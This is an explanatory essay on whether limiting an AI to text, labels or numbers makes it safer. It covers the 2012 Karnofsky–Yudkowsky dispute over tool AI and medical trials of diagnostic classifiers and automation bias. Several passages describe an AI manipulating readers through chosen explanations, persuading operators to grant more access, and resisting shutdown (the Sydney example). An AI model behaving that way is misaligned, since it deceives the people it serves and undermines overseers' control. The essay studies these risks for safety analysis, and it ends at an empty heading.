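# Does restricting an AI's output make it less dangerous?

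## What it means to restrict an AI's output

An AI system affects the world through its output. A spam filter produces a label, a weather model produces numbers, a chatbot produces text, and the controller of a robot arm sends signals to motors. An output restriction limits the form of that output, for example to text only, one label from a fixed list, or a single probability. Researchers proposed such limits as a safety measure well before chatbots became common, mostly for highly capable future systems. The idea now also appears in arguments about medical software, chatbots and new designs for AI. It appeals to people partly because it seems to require no knowledge of how the AI works inside.

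### The claim at its strongest

An AI can do harm only by changing something in the world. A system that outputs only text, a label or a number changes only what appears on a screen. Any further effect depends on a person who reads the output and decides to act on it, and that person can decline. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay critical of restricting AIs in this way, presents the case for it as a question: if such systems cannot take any actions, how could they do anything that people do not approve of?

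The argument's great attraction is that it does not depend on the AI having good aims. Nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If the argument holds, a misaligned system that can only print answers is harmless until somebody acts on one. Sometimes the reader can check the answer before acting on it. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together.

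This argument depends mainly on two steps. The first is the premise that printing text is not an action. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) rejects it, arguing that a language model that answers questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text, though it has less control over events than other agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about an AI inside a sealed-off computer, which can still affect things because its operators read what it writes. A more careful claim is that such a system acts only through its readers. That is still a considerable limit, but it makes the argument depend even more on the second step, which concerns whether there is a person between the output and its effects, whether they understand what they are reading, and what they want.

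### Tools, oracles, agents and advisers

Four overlapping terms recur in the debate. A tool AI works out and displays information or plans that a person can use or ignore; a common example is a route planner such as Google Maps. An oracle is an AI, usually imagined as very capable, that affects the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives a similar definition. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. An advisory-only system gives its output to a person, who makes the decision.

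The philosopher Nick Bostrom later compared the oracle, which answers questions, with two less restricted designs: the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range objectives on its own. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes on his book, points out that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle's owner can ask it for the plan a genie would have carried out, and then carry out that plan themselves. Knowing a system's type is therefore little help in judging how much it can bring about.

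"Agent" has the least settled definition of the four terms. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, reports no widely accepted definition and instead uses several properties that a system can have to varying degrees. One is "directness of impact", meaning that the system's actions can affect the world with little or no human mediation. An advisory-only system lacks this property by design but may well have the others. For example, a chatbot can receive a loosely worded goal, work out for itself how to reach it, and return the result as text.

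The form of an answer also doesn't show how it was produced. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares a model that only returns a response with an "agentic oracle", which may break a goal into parts, revise its plan, and inspect or modify files and databases before it responds. The caller sees only a response from either one. A system that gives a user one paragraph of text may have changed a database to write it. An output restriction protects anyone only if it covers every channel out of the system, including the ones the user never sees.

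### Form, capability and role

People who call an AI restricted may mean that its output has a limited form, that it can do only one kind of task, or that it gives advice and a person decides. An AI can be restricted in one of these senses but not another, as two systems for reading medical images illustrate.

Suppose a hospital uses a small image classifier that takes in a picture of a growth and outputs "benign" or "malignant". Its developers showed a neural network many thousands of such pictures, each with the correct diagnosis, and adjusted the network until its answers matched. The classifier's output is restricted, and its capability is also narrow. If an engineer removed the restriction and read every number inside the network, they would find information about edges, textures and shapes in pictures of growths, but nothing about chemistry or computer code.

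A second hospital uses a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, including some it was not built for. Developers often adapt such models to a speciality; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images. This hospital then adds a few lines of program code that discard all of the model's output except one of the two words. The two systems look the same to the doctor, because each takes in a picture and returns a word. But the second model has kept much of what it learned about language, chemistry and programming, and anyone who can edit those few lines can regain access to it. Even with the lines in place, limiting the model to yes-or-no answers gives little protection if users may type any question they like, because twenty such answers are enough to single out one possibility among about a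 million.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model from a system. Its example is GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combined several models with a chat window, filters and web access. In these terms, narrow capability is a property of the model, whereas an output restriction is usually part of the system around it, which is the easiest part to change.

Restricting an AI's output also doesn't determine whether the AI advises or decides. A spam filter's output is about as restricted as possible, yet on many mail servers the filter decides where a message goes, because a program moves the message out of sight and no person reviews the label. The hospital's small classifier gives advice as long as a doctor reads its labels. If the hospital links it to software that cancels follow-up appointments for every "benign" result, the classifier becomes a decision-maker, although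 neither the network nor its output has changed.

| System | What it emits | What it can do | What acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier in a clinic | One of two labels | One task | A doctor |
| Same classifier linked to booking software | One of two labels | One task | A program |
| General-purpose model behind a two-word filter | One of two labels | Many tasks | A doctor |
| Text-only chatbot | Text | Many tasks | Whoever reads it |
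| Self-driving car | Steering and braking commands | One task | The car |

The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose AI, because researchers can adapt models of that sort to tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. Genewein and colleagues cite an earlier version of AlphaFold as a system that is superhuman in a single domain. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a law that permitted only narrow AI would ban AlphaFold's successors under the first and allow them under the second.

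### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

To explain what an output restriction takes away, we first need to explain what makes a system an agent. *The Scientist AI*, a paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, the non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes agency as having three components, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

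Affordances are the means to act. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one state of the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred state. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

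Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to see from outside, and Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate it with two classifiers. One is trained with log likelihood, which scores the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If a fraction q of similar-looking growths are malignant and the network reports a probability p of malignancy, its average score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is highest when p = q, so training pushes the network to report the true frequency. The other classifier is trained with double weight on malignant cases. Its average score is 2q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when p = 2q/(1 + q), so it reports a one-in-five chance of malignancy as one in three. A hospital might want this, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, but the weighting still builds a preference into a system that outputs only a single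 number.

Restricting an AI's output reduces its affordances but does not change its intelligence or goals. A chatbot that emits only text may still be highly intelligent and have something like goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train present-day assistants to please, which amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, and that this can lead to goals nobody intended.

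Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of intelligence, goal-directedness or affordances substantially reduces the risk, and that an intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a somewhat stronger claim, that eliminating one component would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss of control. Its example of having no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, whom it treats as unable to act on the world at all. A chatbot that converses with users is far from meeting that condition. LawZero's own design, the Scientist AI, limits both affordances and goal-directedness, on the grounds that agency comes in degrees and a safety measure should have a backup.

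Some critics doubt that the components stay separate. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* accepts the three-way analysis but argues that enough intelligence can lead to the other two "trivially". For instance, a sufficiently able system might talk its operators into giving it more access. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related point in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he called a powerful optimiser that does not share human values frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". This objection does not apply to the small image classifier, which could not persuade anybody of anything, but it is serious for a text-only system much more capable than its readers. No experiment on present systems can settle whether it is right about such a system.

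### Four routes to harm

If an AI can only emit text, a label or a number, harm can still come about in at least four ways.

The output may mislead or hurt the person who reads it. For example, a doctor might send a patient home because of a wrong label, or someone in distress might take a chatbot's bad advice. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A misaligned system would cause harm in the same way if it chose its answers for their effect on the reader. The original argument relied on a person who could decline to act on the output, but in these cases the person sees no reason to decline.

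The person who reads an AI's output may intend harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists ways a person could exploit even a system with no goals, such as designing biological weapons, making better explosives and tailoring propaganda to its audience. Restricting the form of the output prevents this kind of misuse only if the permitted form has no room for the dangerous content. A single label for a medical image is too short to hold a set of instructions that would fit on a page of text.

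Someone may connect a model's output to a machine that acts, usually through a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that feeds the model inputs and acts on its outputs. The code prompts the model for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the reply, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Each reply is still only text, but the loop as a whole pursues the goal without a person involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models run as chatbots.

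Finally, someone else may build a system without the restriction. Unlike the other routes, this one would not show up in the restricted system's record. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to face continued economic pressure to reduce human oversight and make systems more autonomous. Freely downloadable models make this route easier. The *Singapore Consensus* puts them only several months behind the best proprietary models, and anyone who downloads one can switch off its external filters.

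A measure can close one of these routes and leave another open, so a single verdict of "safe" can hide the risks that remain. For a similar reason, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends that governments analyse misuse by people separately from loss of control, which arises within the AI system. Government institutions already divide this work differently. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

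### Harm to individuals and catastrophe

The size of the harm matters as well as how it happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* separates the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity, and points out that an unlikely event can deserve as much worry as a common one if its consequences are bad enough. A misread scan injures one patient, while a weapon of mass destruction could kill a great many people. The worst outcome AI researchers discuss if people lose control of AI is human extinction.

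An output restriction may work well against one scale of harm and badly against another. The small classifier poses no plausible threat of catastrophe because its capability is narrow, not because it can output only two labels, and that restriction does little to prevent the ordinary harm of a wrong diagnosis. Restricting a general-purpose model to text may do more to prevent catastrophe, because it removes the model's most direct means of acting at scale, but it leaves a user who takes bad advice no better protected.

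The value of human review also depends on the stakes. Suppose readers catch 99 of every 100 bad answers. That would be an excellent record in a clinic, where each miss affects one patient and the staff can learn from it. It is poor protection if one of those hundred answers could help someone start an epidemic, because a single miss may be enough and there may be no chance to correct it.

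## Google Maps as a model for safe AI: the 2012 dispute

The best-known argument for tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the risks of future AI and whose staff included Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what people can do, would be an agent, and it hoped to work out in advance how to give it good goals. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a simpler option, which he modelled on Google Maps.

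The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces this part of the critique. Google Maps, as Karnofsky understood it, compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, yet it has no reason to trick him, because it has no goal that depends on which road he takes. He believed an AGI could work the same way.

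### Two steps, one of them replaceable

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user by reporting what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose whether the program executes A or reports on it. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

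Karnofsky distinguished this design from the oracles that earlier writers had discussed, which were agents either locked in a box or carefully built to want to answer helpfully. His tool would have no wants. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong plan first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

He had set out the design in more detail a year earlier, in an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. The emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) include a short program in pseudocode for a "Google Maps AGI". It works like this:

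1. The program takes in the user's request and turns it into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Karnofsky assumed that this needs only a human-level grasp of what a speaker wants.
2. A loop goes through a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. For each action, a prediction function forecasts the outcome from a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process. Karnofsky pictured human methods of prediction running on better hardware.
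4. The utility function scores the forecast outcome.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, the program stores this action as the new leader.
6. When the loop ends, the program reports the leader. An interface like that of Google Maps breaks the plan into parts and shows what would happen at different times and under different assumptions.

The program uses a prediction function f and a utility function u to find the action a for which u(f(a, D)) is highest, where D is the available data. It displays that action but has no code to carry it out. Karnofsky said that only the prediction function would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him.

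Tallinn picked the prediction function, and later said that it hid all the potential problems. He argued that a system that could predict the world well enough to count as an AGI would itself be an AGI, and that someone would have to show that it had no side effects while it worked, such as taking over extra computers to find an answer. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions all the time without performing them, and that he could not see how applying a formula to fixed data would interfere with the world.

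Tallinn also worried that somebody might attach a trivial "master" program, much like a present-day scaffold, that carried out whatever the tool proposed. In his example, the master program repeatedly queried the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he was more worried about a greedy or malicious owner using it to develop superweapons. He thought the tool was safe if its owner had good intentions and accepted checks from other people. So even the main proponent of tool AI did not think that limiting an AI to displaying plans would prevent misuse.

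### Why a planner cannot try everything

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best approach, but thought that making one safe would take much the same skills as making an agent safe. He listed four "magical" components, meaning parts whose workings nobody had explained: one for understanding what the user wants, one for modeling the world, one for finding a good plan without trying every action, and one for explaining the plan to the user.

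Yudkowsky's objection to the planner starts with the loop in Karnofsky's program, which goes through all possible actions. Real planners cannot do that. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. To find the fastest route, a planner can treat the road network as junctions joined by roads, each with a travel time. A* search (pronounced "A star"), a standard method, keeps a list of partial routes. For each one, it adds the travel time so far, g, to an estimate of the time remaining, h, and it always extends the partial route with the lowest g + h. If h is never higher than the actual time remaining, the method finds the fastest route.

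On a large map this may be too slow. Programmers can then use weighted A*, which ranks partial routes by g + wh, where w is a number greater than 1. The extra weight pulls the search towards the destination, so the program usually examines fewer routes. However, it guarantees only that the resulting route takes at most w times as long as the fastest one. With w = 1.5, a driver whose fastest route takes 40 minutes might get one that takes an hour. The route the program returns now depends on the details of the search as well as on the score.

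The Rubik's Cube shows how hard the search can be even when scoring is easy. Anyone can check a solution by making the moves and counting them. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People had to study the structure of the puzzle and write new programs to exploit it, because running ordinary human intuition on a faster computer would not have been enough. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool able to improve on humanity's solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

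That is a good argument that the tool would not be simple, but a weaker one that it would be dangerous, since a planner that examines only some plans may just return mediocre ones. The more serious problem is the component that explains the plan.

### When the explanation becomes part of the plan

The right to refuse an AI's plan is of little use to someone who has to take the plan on faith. If a player asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended moving a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A tool might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky noted that people in 2012 could not even have verified for themselves that the protein would fold as the tool predicted.

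One remedy is to require plans that the user can understand, but this makes the user's beliefs one of the things the program optimises. The program needs a measure of understanding, such as how closely the user's beliefs about a plan match its real consequences, and it has to choose between explanations by predicting how each would change those beliefs.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a forum commenter's example, in which a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Suppose the tool scores each answer by the chance that the disease will be gone, minus the share of the user's savings that it costs. A treatment that has a 90 per cent chance of success and costs a fifth of the savings scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The tool could instead tell the user that the disease is incurable and death is near, and predict that the user will respond by ending their life. The disease would then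 be gone at no cost, so this message scores 1 and the tool would choose it over the treatment.

Requiring accuracy would not exclude the message, because the user does die soon, as the tool predicted. This is an extreme case of performative prediction, in which people's response to a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. A tool that instead scores only how good the final outcome is might choose a falsehood that leads the user to a good outcome, and one that scores the user's happiness might score highest by persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

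The disease example, however, requires changing Karnofsky's program so that it scores messages by what happens after the user reads them. In the original, the loop scores actions and a separate routine displays the highest-scoring one. The score u(f(a, D)) covers what would happen if somebody carried out the treatment but not the effect of reading the report, so frightening the user would not raise the score. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether a strong planner can leave the effects of its display out of its score.

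Karnofsky thought it could, and in the comments under the reply he proposed a test case based on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures not driven by a utility function. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means.

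Yudkowsky had two main doubts. First, AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, using every kind of internal model at once, so it offers no concepts that a person could read. Second, any plan has far too many consequences to list, so someone or something must choose which to mention. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music collection, and a tool that did not know people value music could leave this consequence out of its summary.

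Karnofsky answered that there are already ways to handle this in ordinary software. He could not understand the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but its route map makes the result clear. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films customers would like. The entry combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that the winners had good ways of finding out, and the two did not settle the point.

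Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argued that nearly the whole problem lies in how the tool summarizes its plans. An efficient plan for a large goal would probably look like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund or commands to type, so people would have to judge it by the tool's description. They could not pick good criteria for summaries by comparing examples, because they would not know what plans the examples described. They could train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, but he doubted that either would be enough for plans that affect the whole future of humanity.

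Armstrong also pointed out that readers' reactions could affect a plan's score even if nobody intended it. People carry out the plan and can stop halfway, so a good forecast has to account for that. A plan to kill a list of people one by one would score badly because somebody would stop it after the first few deaths, which is a real benefit of leaving execution to people. But the same calculation favours any plan that people will not want to stop until it is too late, including a harmful one that looks attractive. Armstrong judged a superintelligent tool only slightly safer than an unrestricted agent.

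A designer could try to avoid this by making the program assume that the user always obeys. Making a plan look attractive would then not raise its score. But the murderous plan would no longer score badly, so people would have to recognise it on the screen and reject it. Karnofsky would probably accept that, since he wanted bad plans to be visible, but the approach works only as long as people can recognise them.

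### What each side has to assume

Yudkowsky's argument applies to tools that can outdo humanity on open-ended problems, but a tool can be very useful without coming anywhere near that. Google Maps, for example, does no original research and writes no code of its own. According to a comment in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, if Google Maps has a goal, it is only to arrange the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. It could not choose words for their effect on a driver's mood, because it has no model of that mood.

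This defence is sound for Google Maps but weak for the Google Maps AGI, which Karnofsky expected to be able to cure every disease. Tallinn had raised this difficulty in May 2011. He argued that the system was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or a full oracle that seemed safe because everyone imagined using it on a narrow problem. Karnofsky did not accept that his system had to be narrow. But much of the real Google Maps's safety comes from its narrow capability, and a general system would lack that limit even if it only displayed plans. Google Maps users can also check its advice easily, since a driver soon finds out whether a road goes where the map shows.

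Karnofsky's conclusion holds for an AGI only if several conditions are met. Programmers must be able to separate planning from execution, and the system must not choose its explanations for their effect on readers. Readers must understand enough to reject a bad plan, and the owner must not misuse the plans or connect them to a machine that carries them out. Separating planning from execution looks like the easiest condition to meet, at least at first, because a developer can leave the system unconnected. Understanding is probably the hardest, because the further a plan goes beyond what people could have devised, the less able they are to judge it.

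Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the tools in question plan better than people across many subjects, that explaining their plans involves predicting and influencing what readers believe, and that nobody can yet define a good explanation precisely enough to optimise for it safely. It does not require the tool to have secret wishes. The weakest assumption is that explaining must involve influencing. Yudkowsky himself allowed that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read directly, though he expected this to be at least hard.

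Yudkowsky debated the question again in September 2021, in a long online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to make predictions could understand the world better than people do while being much less agentic. He saw some support for this in GPT-3, a text-predicting model from OpenAI, which could do various reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky made the familiar point that an AI's answers are outputs that affect the world. He also argued that skill at solving hard problems and skill at manipulating people overlap a great deal, much as the skill of driving red cars carries over to blue ones.

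Yudkowsky conceded that a "shallow" system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining many memorised patterns with a lot of search. Mathematics suits a display-only system unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and nobody has to trust the system's explanation. A plan for curing a disease or running an economy can't be checked this way.

### How the forecasts fared

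The two men also disagreed about what people would build. Karnofsky argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. Yudkowsky pointed to software that acts without consulting anyone: computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later argued that agents would displace tools because they would be more useful.

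Karnofsky revised his view first. In September 2016, he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts worried about these risks, but that he no longer thought they had such a reason. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his technical grounds. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that succeeds, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

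The opacity of neural networks weakens the 2012 argument more than the ease of building agents does. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show people its reasoning and leave them to carry out any action. Developers can still prevent a neural network from acting, but they cannot clearly show users how it reached its answer, because nobody knows how to read its calculations.

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, West (2023) asked other forum users which side had been right, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison answered on 9 April that both had been "fairly wrong", because AI had become more general than the tool camp would have predicted but remained "extremely non-agentic". Oliver Habryka disputed the second part the same day, noting that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down.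 On 10 April Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that AI was by default heading towards the kind of agents Yudkowsky's institute had feared. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and nobody had coordinated to keep them that way. Developers have since turned chatbots into agents, so his forecast came true well before the five years were up.

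Developers' preference for agents is evidence against Karnofsky's forecast, but a tool could still be safer than an agent. One participant in West's discussion argued that it would not be, because the danger lies in any answer good enough to steer the future, whoever carries it out. That argument goes too far if Armstrong was right that people would at least stop a plan they could see was murderous.

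*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised a problem for Yudkowsky's side. Researchers there had often illustrated the risk with the enchanted broom that floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. One commenter observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, mostly interpreted plain requests with decent common sense. Understanding what a user wants, one of Yudkowsky's four unexplained components, has thus proved easier than his reply suggested. This progress does not solve the problem with explanations and may make it worse, because a system that understands people well can also better predict which words will persuade them.

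## Diagnostic classifiers that advise a doctor

Karnofsky's case for tool AI relied on a user who could judge the tool's advice and reject it. Medicine provides evidence on how well people do this with much simpler tools. Some hospitals and screening programmes use classifiers that give a doctor a score or label for an image, and researchers have measured how often the software is right and what doctors do when it is wrong. Since an image classifier cannot try to persuade the doctor, any harm has to come from its errors and how people handle them.

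### From a scan to a label

To a computer, a scan is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. A trained neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers and ends with a single number z. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a value between 0 and 1. When z is 0, p is 0.5, and when z is 3, p is about 0.95. Developers usually read p as the probability of disease, but this is justified only if p matches how often patients have the disease. For example, about 20 per cent of patients with a p of 0.2 should turn out to have it.

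The program then compares the probability p with a threshold and prints "suspicious" if p is above it and "clear" if p is below. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a needless follow-up. Suppose a missed case is c times as bad. The expected harm is c × p for clearing a patient and 1 − p for calling them back, so calling them back is better whenever p is above 1/(1 + c). If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold should be 0.05.

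Developers can build the same caution into the network itself. The classifier that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, which gives malignant cases double weight, reports a true risk of q as 2q/(1 + q). With a threshold of 0.5, it flags everyone whose true risk is above one in three. An unweighted classifier with c = 2 flags the same people, because 1/(1 + 2) is also one third. The unweighted one is easier to check, since the preference is in one line of ordinary code and the doctor can still see the true risk.

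A classifier's sensitivity at a given threshold is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening, 0.6 per cent of them are ill, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as suspicious | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Cleared | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
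| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds 54 of the 60 cases but also raises 497 false alarms, so only about one flag in ten is right, mostly because the disease is rare. In a specialist clinic where half the patients were ill, about 95 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be right. A "clear" label in the screening programme is wrong only about once in 1,575 times. A doctor who never questioned a "clear" label would almost always be right, which makes it hard to stay alert for the six people whose disease the classifier missed.

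### A trial with 106,000 women

This kind of software can bring benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or to screening with AI support. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist then read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

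Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
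| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights the 12 per cent drop in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The university also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent.

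The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group gives 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Had they not been found at screening, some of the extra cancers might have appeared only after the two years were up, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers. Even so, in a large randomised trial, screening with AI found more cancers with much less work and no rise in false alarms.

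Besides advising radiologists, the software in MASAI gave a score that determined whether a second radiologist would look at the images. That decision depended on which version of the software the clinic was running. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even though the output is still a number from 1 to 10.

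### When the advice is wrong

MASAI measured how radiologists and software performed together, but it did not isolate the cases where the software was wrong. Other researchers have planted errors in a machine's suggestions to study automation bias, the tendency to accept such suggestions when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule them.

In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very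 experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, with a far higher error rate than that of software in clinical use, so the experiment shows that even experts can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

Software can also mislead a doctor by missing something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. If those rates held for the six missed cases in the screening example, a doctor working alone would catch about four and a doctor using the classifier about two. The study was small and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors, so the true gap may well be smaller.

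Experience seems to help, though how much it helps varies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This is more encouraging than the Dratsch result, but a study of nine readers is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

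A recent randomised trial tested whether 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI would still follow its bad advice. The doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. According to Sánchez, this group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it could not show whether the course helped, but the course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice.

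Warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice on each case was likely to be. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. However, the traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models, so it would probably show green if all three shared ChatGPT's mistake.

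Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on difficult written cases, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped the physicians so little. Sánchez suggests that the benefit depends on how easily a doctor can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a spot that the software has marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If that is right, human review should work better for diagnostic classifiers than for almost any other kind of AI, but the results for them are still mixed.

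### Doctors' skills without the software

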